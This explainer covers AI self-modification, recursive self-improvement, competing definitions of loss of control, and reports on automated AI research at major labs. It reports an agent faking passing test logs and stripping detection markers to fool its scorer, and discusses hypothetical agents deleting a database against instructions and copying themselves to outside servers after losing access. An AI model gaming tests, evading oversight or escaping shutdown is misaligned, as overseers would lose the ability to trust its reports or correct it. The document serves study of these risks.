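# AI self-modification and the point at which human control is thought to be lost

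## What do self-modification and loss of control mean?

Self-modification is a change that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes to its own software, its own training or its own tests of success. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers have connected the two since the 1960s, because a system that improves itself might gain ability faster than its overseers can follow. Neither term has a precise boundary. Self-modification includes both a program adding a line to its own notes and a program producing the data for its own retraining. Writers differ even more widely on loss of control. Some apply the phrase to mishaps that already occur, while others apply it only to an outcome that nobody could reverse.

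### The parts of an AI system

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. Most models today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how strongly the network's nodes act on one another. A training run, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly passing examples through the model and adjusting the weights so that the outputs improve. In pre-training, the model picks up patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour with further examples or with rewards for desirable outputs. Training uses compute, meaning computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. After training, the weights normally stay the same until somebody trains the model again.

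A model by itself only returns outputs, so developers surround it with ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold consists of written instructions, tools, a memory, and control code that feeds each result back to the model. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent, which can take an action, observe the result and choose the next action with little or no human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines most of these terms in much the same way. Governments commissioned this review of the science after a 2023 summit on AI safety.

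Suppose a company that sells payroll software uses a coding agent. When an engineer gives it a bug report, the agent reads the code, writes a fix, runs the tests and submits the change for approval. The company then lets the agent modify itself in three steps.

At first, it may edit only its own instructions. After a failed repair, it adds a note to check how each country writes dates. The weights stay the same, and an engineer can read the note in seconds and delete it.

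Later the company lets the agent edit its own code, meaning the scaffold. The agent can now give itself a new tool, lengthen its memory, run several copies of itself side by side, or rewrite the part of the program that runs the tests. The weights still don't change, and the company can restore an old version. But a reviewer has far more to read, and some edits may alter the checks the reviewer relies on.

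Finally, the agent may write its own training data. It collects only its successful repairs, and the company trains the model on them, which changes the model's weights. An engineer can read the training examples but cannot tell from billions of new weights how the model will behave differently, and has to test it to find out.

At every step, an evaluator has to determine whether a change is an improvement. The evaluator may be a set of tests, another model or a person. If the agent proposes, checks and applies its changes with no human review, the process is a closed loop.

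### From Good's machine to AI systems that build successors

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

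Good's argument assumes that the process can repeat, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with one AI system creating a second, which creates a third, each better at research than the last. Ord allows that the gains might instead fizzle out quickly, and he and others have since modelled the question mathematically. Good's argument also assumes that design requires only intelligence, whereas a new model today also needs compute, data and time for experiments.

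Good favoured building such a machine, and even thought human survival depended on building it early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make. The quotation ends there in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but a longer version in a book excerpt on Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good therefore saw an intelligence explosion and a loss of control as separate events, and hoped for an explosion in which people kept control.

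Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later developed the idea under the name of recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with distinguishing recursive improvement, which increases a system's capacity to improve, from improvement that only makes it better at its tasks. The payroll agent's note about dates makes it better only at payroll faults. A rewrite of its scaffold would be recursive if it made the agent better at finding useful rewrites.

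People use the same term for two different processes. In one, a single program takes its own files as input and improves them. In the other, AI systems do the work of a research laboratory, writing code, running experiments and producing data, to create an entirely new system. Ord deliberately includes both, along with every mixture of human and machine labour, but the difference matters for control. The payroll agent that edits its scaffold is in one place, and the company can compare its old and new versions. In the research process, no system has to alter itself. People approve the budget and start the training runs for each successor, at least at first, so they have more chances to intervene, but there is no single program to restore or switch off. Ord identifies a danger specific to a chain of successors, which is that one system with goals its developers never intended could deliberately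 corrupt every system after it.

For about half a century, all this was theory. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), several young companies, including one called Recursive, now pursue it as their business, and the largest AI developers are also giving it much thought.

### Four accounts of losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report's glossary instead says there is "no clear path to regaining control". A situation with a clear but extremely costly path would therefore meet the first definition but not the second. They say control is lost only if the system has the ability to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

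The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two forms of loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown, whether or not somebody designed it to. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee or because people trust the systems too much to keep checking. The 2026 edition focuses on severe cases of the active form and treats ordinary misbehaviour as a reliability problem.

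In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without being told to, because a workout would do the passenger good. Safety may increase from explicit to delegated control, since literal obedience is dangerous, but human control decreases until the machine is in charge. Yampolskiy adds that losing control means only that people no longer decide, which need not be a disaster.

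Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They exclude delegated control from their study, though Yampolskiy considers it the clearest case of people not being in charge. They also distinguish control from alignment. An aligned system pursues what its developers intend. They argue that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that developers might also keep control of a misaligned one with enough safety measures.

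A third approach sorts events by their damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail for an estimate of economic cost. They compared these on two scales. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of stopping the system from doing more harm and of interrupting the harm already under way. From this they drew three degrees:

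- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can manage it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They took the figure, adjusted for inflation, from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security judged when a cyberattack on data becomes a national event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The cheapest cost about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the border, so they infer that "loss of control" should not cover the smaller failures of today's systems. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the scenarios are ones researchers chose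 to describe in detail, and people seldom write detailed scenarios about small accidents. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both scales, so their graph cannot show an event that is cheap but very hard to stop.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it needs no action, and nobody who hopes to win a fair lottery is in control of winning. Whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or humanity, must meet four requirements:

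- **Goal setting and resetting.** They can choose goals and change them later.
- **A working control loop.** They, or the system they rely on, can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- **Requisite variety.** They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The term comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the disturbances it faces.
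- **Goal alignment.** The smaller goals inside the system serve the larger one and do not work against each other.

On this account, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by machine-made false evidence has lost some control, although no machine has taken over the court.

### Three incidents at the payroll company

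The differences show up when the same agent goes wrong in different ways. Suppose first that the only part of itself the agent may edit is its instructions. An engineer tells it to change nothing, but it deletes the customer database, and the company restores the data from a backup. Stix and colleagues cite a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database against explicit instructions.

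Suppose next that the agent, now free to edit its scaffold, has rewritten the test program and submits several hundred changes a day. The engineers approve the changes without reading them, and customers have no complaints.

In the last incident, the agent has helped train its own successor. The successor copies itself to rented servers and keeps running after the company withdraws its access. Finding and removing the copies takes six months and costs $50 million.

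| Has anyone lost control? | Bengio and colleagues | Yampolskiy | Stix and colleagues | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | No, the backup puts it right | One order failed, but people are still in charge | No, a deviation | The engineer did, for one task; the company did not |
| Unread changes | In the passive form, on a small scale | Yes, the company has delegated control | No, there is no harm to measure | Depends on whether the company can still check the payslips |
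| Escaped copies | Yes, if $50 million counts as extremely costly | Yes, the system ignores the order to stop | A deviation by cost, though hard to contain | The company did; humanity did not |

The definitions disagree most about the unread changes. By Yampolskiy's standard, the company has given up control even if the software works better than ever. Stix and colleagues have nothing to rate on their scales. Chin and colleagues would ask whether the company can check the payslips without relying on the tests the agent rewrote, a question the other accounts leave out. If accountants compare a sample with the contracts each month and can have the agent replaced, the company may be in control without reading any code. If the rewritten tests are its only source of information, its control loop has failed at the sensing stage, and the lack of complaints may be luck.

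The damage scale does not fit the escaped copies well. Fifty million dollars is far below $1.4 billion, but a six-month hunt hardly counts as "easy to contain". The cost test in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a related problem because it does not specify whose costs count. A cost of $50 million could put a payroll company out of business but would be a tiny part of a national budget.

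Retraining can also lead to a loss of control even when no copy escapes. Under Uuk and colleagues' test, developers lose control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer the retrained model. This could happen months before the model does any damage, or even if it never does any.

### A single point or a matter of degree

Much of the language describing a single point at which humans lose control goes back to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that Vinge wrote in 1983 that creating intelligences greater than our own would be a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Elon Musk placed the world "on the event horizon" in February 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that June that the world was already past it. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which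 nothing returns, so anyone who uses the image assumes a single crossing with no way back. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) more plainly describes a point past which AI systems that build better AI systems no longer require human intervention.

A process that needs no human help is not yet a process that humans cannot stop. If the payroll agent retrained itself every night in a closed loop, it would need nobody, and the company could still cut off its compute in the morning. To get from the one to the other an argument needs an extra premise, either that improvement outruns people's ability to notice and respond, or that the system acts to prevent them from responding. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the first of these as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

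*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>. The formula cannot be used to determine when control ends because, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede, neither quantity has an agreed unit and safeguards may still be adequate while the gap grows.

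Yampolskiy takes an all-or-nothing view of control because of the stakes. He grants that some systems are fully controllable, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He holds that partial safety is impossible where extinction is possible. Someone who accepts that premise will agree that there are degrees of control over weaker systems but consider them irrelevant.

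Authors who treat loss of control as a matter of degree measure things that come in amounts, such as damage, difficulty of containment, or the number of goals that people can still reach. They can still accept that there is a point of no return. Stix and colleagues use a scale that ends at one, but they doubt that anyone could recognise the moment. They call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control ended, especially in advance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of their work, defines a "state of vulnerability" as one in which a system already has, or could obtain, enough ability, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to set off a bounded or strict loss. The payroll company might enter a smaller version of that state when somebody lets the agent rent its own servers, well before any copy leaves the company.

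## How do AI systems change themselves today?

All three of the payroll agent's steps have counterparts in working systems. Researchers have built agents that revise their own answers, rewrite their own scaffolds, produce their own training data and, in a few cases, help choose the tests they must pass. They all use much the same loop, in which the system proposes a change, an evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps the change if the score is good enough.

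The changes differ in how long they last. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers posted since 2024. They write that a revised answer disappears when the task ends, that adjustments to weights during use may last for a session, and that edits to a scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

### Revised answers and temporary weights

The simplest loop changes only the model's output. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it. The weakness is that the writer and critic are the same model. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse. In a later experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new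 information fell by 55% over the rounds, so the models were mostly rewording. A single outside check in the third round restored progress. Such checks are easy to get in programming, because a program can be run against tests that it either passes or fails.

A model can also retrain while it works on a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TTT-Discover that does this. The model picks a promising earlier attempt and writes new code, which an automatic scorer rewards based on a measure such as the program's speed. The system then adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind of attempt that scored well, and repeats the process. A full run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts each and costs about $500.

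Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, raises the average reward. A discovery needs only one excellent attempt, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues maximise a different quantity:

log E[*e*<sup>β*R*</sup>]

Here *R* is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much weight the best attempts get. If β is 3, an attempt that scores 2 has about 20 times the influence of one that scores 1. On one task, speeding up a small program for an AI chip, the system's entry ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

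The new weights are only used to produce that program, and nobody needs them afterwards, so a change to the weights can last less time than a line in an agent's notes.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The best-known system for rewriting a scaffold is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They started with one simple coding agent and ran this loop 80 times:

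1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent may be picked.
2. A model studies the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

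After about two weeks, the agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The individual discoveries were mundane, such as replacing a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

The model's weights never changed. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, so the gains were not specific to one model. In one control run, the original agent made every change, and progress soon tapered off. Another run kept no archive, and one bad edit hampered everything that came after it. Twice in the line that led to the best agent, an agent scored lower than its parent, so a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned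 that line.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its tests. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* agents that printed a log of passing tests without having run any. The log became part of the agents' input, so they went on as if their code worked. The researchers then set up a separate run to fix this. The software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and a hidden scoring function treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of a faked tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so that the scorer could no longer detect the tool calls it still faked.

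That agent had not been given access to the scoring function, but it could still game its score by editing the records the function relied on. The researchers caught the change because the archive preserves every edit. That is some reassurance, though they already had reason to look closely at an experiment about faking. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents gamed the score this way more often when they could see the scoring code.

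Later systems let agents change more of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable, so that an agent could improve its way of improving. The system roughly matched its predecessor on coding and also worked on other tasks. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from zero to 71%, though it started at zero only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Stronger evidence came when the researchers moved the evolved procedures to an unfamiliar task, grading olympiad mathematics. The original procedure had produced almost no improvement there in 50 rounds, while the transferred ones produced a great deal. This is recursive improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, but the researchers caution that the models, tasks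 and evaluation were fixed and that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a parent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools in the middle of a job. Companies also use the technique. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, M2.7 spent 100 rounds rewriting a programming scaffold with no human help and gained 30% on the company's own tests.

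### Training on data the model made

In self-training, the changes go into weights that the developer means to keep. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system with one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes training examples based on it, sometimes with settings for the training run. The system trains the model on those examples, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The outer loop rewards the model for examples that led to better answers, so it learns to write better ones. Accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own examples worked better than those written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

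While SEAL automates one part of training, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents all of the post-training for a model with 30 billion weights. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different change to the data or training method. A coordinating agent then read the results and planned the next round. No one intervened between the set-up and the final entry in a public reasoning competition. The resulting model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87.

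Partway through, new recipes had pushed the system's internal score to a record 0.93 or 0.94, while the competition score stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The coordinator then stopped trying to raise the internal score and asked for changes that might lower it but raise the competition score. Chen and colleagues treat this as the first practical sign that a loop can detect the corruption of its own measure. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the coordinator relied on a better measure that people had supplied. Its fixed rules, which it could not edit, already ranked the competition score above the internal one and required it to monitor the gap between them.

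### Gains that return through the infrastructure

An AI system can speed up its successors without changing its own code or weights. The main example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. A person writes the instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the agent to encryption software. Language models propose edits, the evaluator runs and ranks the resulting programs, and the best correct ones go into a database for use in the next round.

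Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. The system also simplified a circuit in an upcoming AI chip and made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it sped up part of the training of its own underlying model family. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms from the project were running across critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

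Such a loop can compound only so far by speeding up one routine. The faster routine shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the routine had taken up about a twentieth of the total time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%, so further gains have to come from elsewhere. Google's engineers also decided what to work on and what to install.

### Changing the evaluator

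None of the systems described so far could change the final measure of their success, at least officially. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of that measure evolve, because nobody has an automatic test for a well-written scientific paper, and a fixed test stops being informative once agents can pass it.

The search runs in periods. During each period, one AI judge that does not change helps grade the agents while rival judges develop. At the end of the period, every judge grades a fixed set of work for which people or tests have already supplied the right verdicts. A rival replaces the current judge only if it grades this work more accurately. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge, because the old and new scores do not measure the same thing.

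Iacob and colleagues show how much harm a replacement can do. Let *Q* be a judge's true accuracy on the fixed set, and suppose that every measurement of it is within η of the truth. Then:

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

If each accuracy measurement is off by at most 3 percentage points, the new judge can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one. This guarantee covers only accuracy on the fixed set, so it is only as reliable as the verdicts in that set.

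On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, an agent that evolved with a changing code reviewer passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for one that evolved under a fixed evaluator. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting, which passed 68.8% without an evolved scaffold. In paper writing, acceptance by a panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The coding result is stronger because real tests confirmed it, while acceptance by AI reviewers doesn't establish that the papers were good.

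### Who validates the change?

Chen and colleagues sort the whole field on a grid. Its columns show what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or AI research itself. Its rows show who validates the improvement. The payroll company could find itself in any of the 12 cells:

| Who validates? | Behaviour in use | Weights, through training | Evaluator | AI research |
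|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each change | An engineer approves every new note | An engineer picks the training examples | An engineer approves every new test | An engineer approves every experiment |
| An automatic signal, while people audit the outcome and control release | Tests accept scaffold edits, and an engineer audits them | Tests pick the examples, and an engineer decides whether to release the model | New tests must agree with past human verdicts, and an engineer audits them | Agents run experiments, and an engineer decides which results to use |
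| Nobody outside the system | Edits go live once they pass the tests | The model retrains nightly and goes straight back to work | The agent rewrites its tests and applies them | Agents design, train and install their successor |

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle row, and the bottom row is sparse throughout. The papers in the middle row describe what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. The alternative, open-ended self-improvement, changes both the system and the criteria for improvement, with nothing outside the system held fixed.

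The finding has limits. Chen and colleagues report the number of papers in each column (393 on behaviour in use, 340 on training, 318 on evaluators and 139 on AI research, with 60 more on theory and safety) but not in each row. One person sorted the papers with the help of keyword rules. The survey covers only what laboratories publish, and the most advanced work may be the least visible. The border between the lower two rows is also unclear. For example, no person approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes one by one, but researchers monitored the runs and could inspect the archive.

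### Why the evaluator matters most for oversight

As long as the evaluator stays fixed, people can give the old and new versions of a system the same test, even if they cannot follow what changed. If the system also rewrites the test, a rising score may mean that the system got better or that the test got easier. The payroll company had this problem when it relied on tests its agent had rewritten. Chen and colleagues single out the closed-loop evaluator, a system that redefines "better" with no human check, as the most consequential cell of their grid.

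Such a system would also have trouble making real progress. When a model judges its own work, the same mistakes affect both the work and the judgment. Suppose the payroll agent has the wrong date for the start of a country's tax year. It uses that date in both the code and the test, so the code passes, and retraining on the "successful" repair entrenches the error. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. Work they cite found that when models reward themselves according to their own confidence, training most reinforces the mistakes they are surest of.

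Model collapse is a separate danger that can occur even when every example is correct. In a *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases and eventually degenerate. Chance alone can start the process. If one in a thousand of the payslips a model generates involves an employee who pays tax in two countries, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on a set with none will produce such payslips even less often, and further training on its own output will not restore them.

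Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is. According to one theoretical result, systems decline if the share of outside information they train on shrinks towards zero. Other researchers have kept self-training stable by filtering the data and tying rewards to something real. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be purely closed, and that nobody knows how little outside information is enough. Good evaluators don't guarantee stability either. In one study of models trained repeatedly to write code, scores on genuine tests rose and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero.

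These limits show that a self-improvement loop needs information from outside, but that information need not come from a person. A proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical argument, and a clock can time a program, without human involvement. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest among evaluators, followed by software tests, AI judges and a model's own confidence. They observe the strongest self-improvement near the top of this ranking. Where such evaluators are available, a system could keep improving without human oversight.

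### Why "self-editing" is too broad a line

Some proposals would make self-modification a red line, something developers must never allow. The term "self-editing" is too broad to define that line. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any procedure by which a system tries to change itself so that a future version does better at a task. The procedure could update the weights, alter how the model works during use, or improve the scaffold. A ban on all self-edits would cover even the payroll agent's note about dates and any agent's memory of its own mistakes.

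The same ban would miss cases that matter more. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of its successors without editing itself, and the agents in A-Evolve-Training rewrote a training recipe while their own rules stayed fixed. A rule against changing the evaluator would come closer to addressing the loss of oversight. But Iacob and colleagues' system replaces its own judges, using a fixed set of verdicts to decide each replacement, so the rule would have to specify whether that is allowed and who may change the fixed set.

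## How much AI research is automated, and could it speed itself up?

AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic and finish almost half of the mid-sized research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. An outside evaluator estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. People still choose the problems and decide which results to use. Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends on how much more research a better model makes possible and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Nobody has measured either rate well.

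### Code, experiments and judgement at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

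Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, interprets the fourfold claim to mean that AI helps as much as making all of every employee's work four times faster, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in a July 2026 piece listed in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done.

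Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. At each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that real training runs would speed up as much.

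Another experiment had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

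Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments in which a researcher had sent a session off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with the human's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Because the 64% comes entirely from cases where the human had erred, the trend between models is more informative than that figure.

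Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress may stall, either because more compute and data don't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. AI may do most of the work while people set directions and judge results, which is where Favaro and Clark think Anthropic is heading. Or AI systems may build their successors by themselves, at a pace set by the available compute. Favaro and Clark warn that in this third future, today's rare misbehaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

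*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. It projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that choosing research problems will be automated as steadily as writing code was.

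### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that before June, the company's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November the heaviest users' bills had reached $23,000 a day.

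These figures measure the work put in, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the total. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating the results. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

In November the company followed up with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which estimated how often agents complete a task with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

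| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The success rates cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which can bias the rates in either direction. Researchers may stop delegating the kinds of task at which agents fail, which would raise the rates, or they may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would lower them. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

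In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents finished about a third of the one-day tasks on their own. These results are compatible because the intern can get help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data had needed at least one intervention. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

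### METR's estimate of the pace

A company that measures its own automation chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. METR criticized one such measurement in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence showed that the model could not do such research, but thought the survey gave it almost no support. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the report overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully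 automating it.

In the next investigation, METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to look for such a speed-up. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

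METR published the result on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier rate.

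The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That last figure may mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

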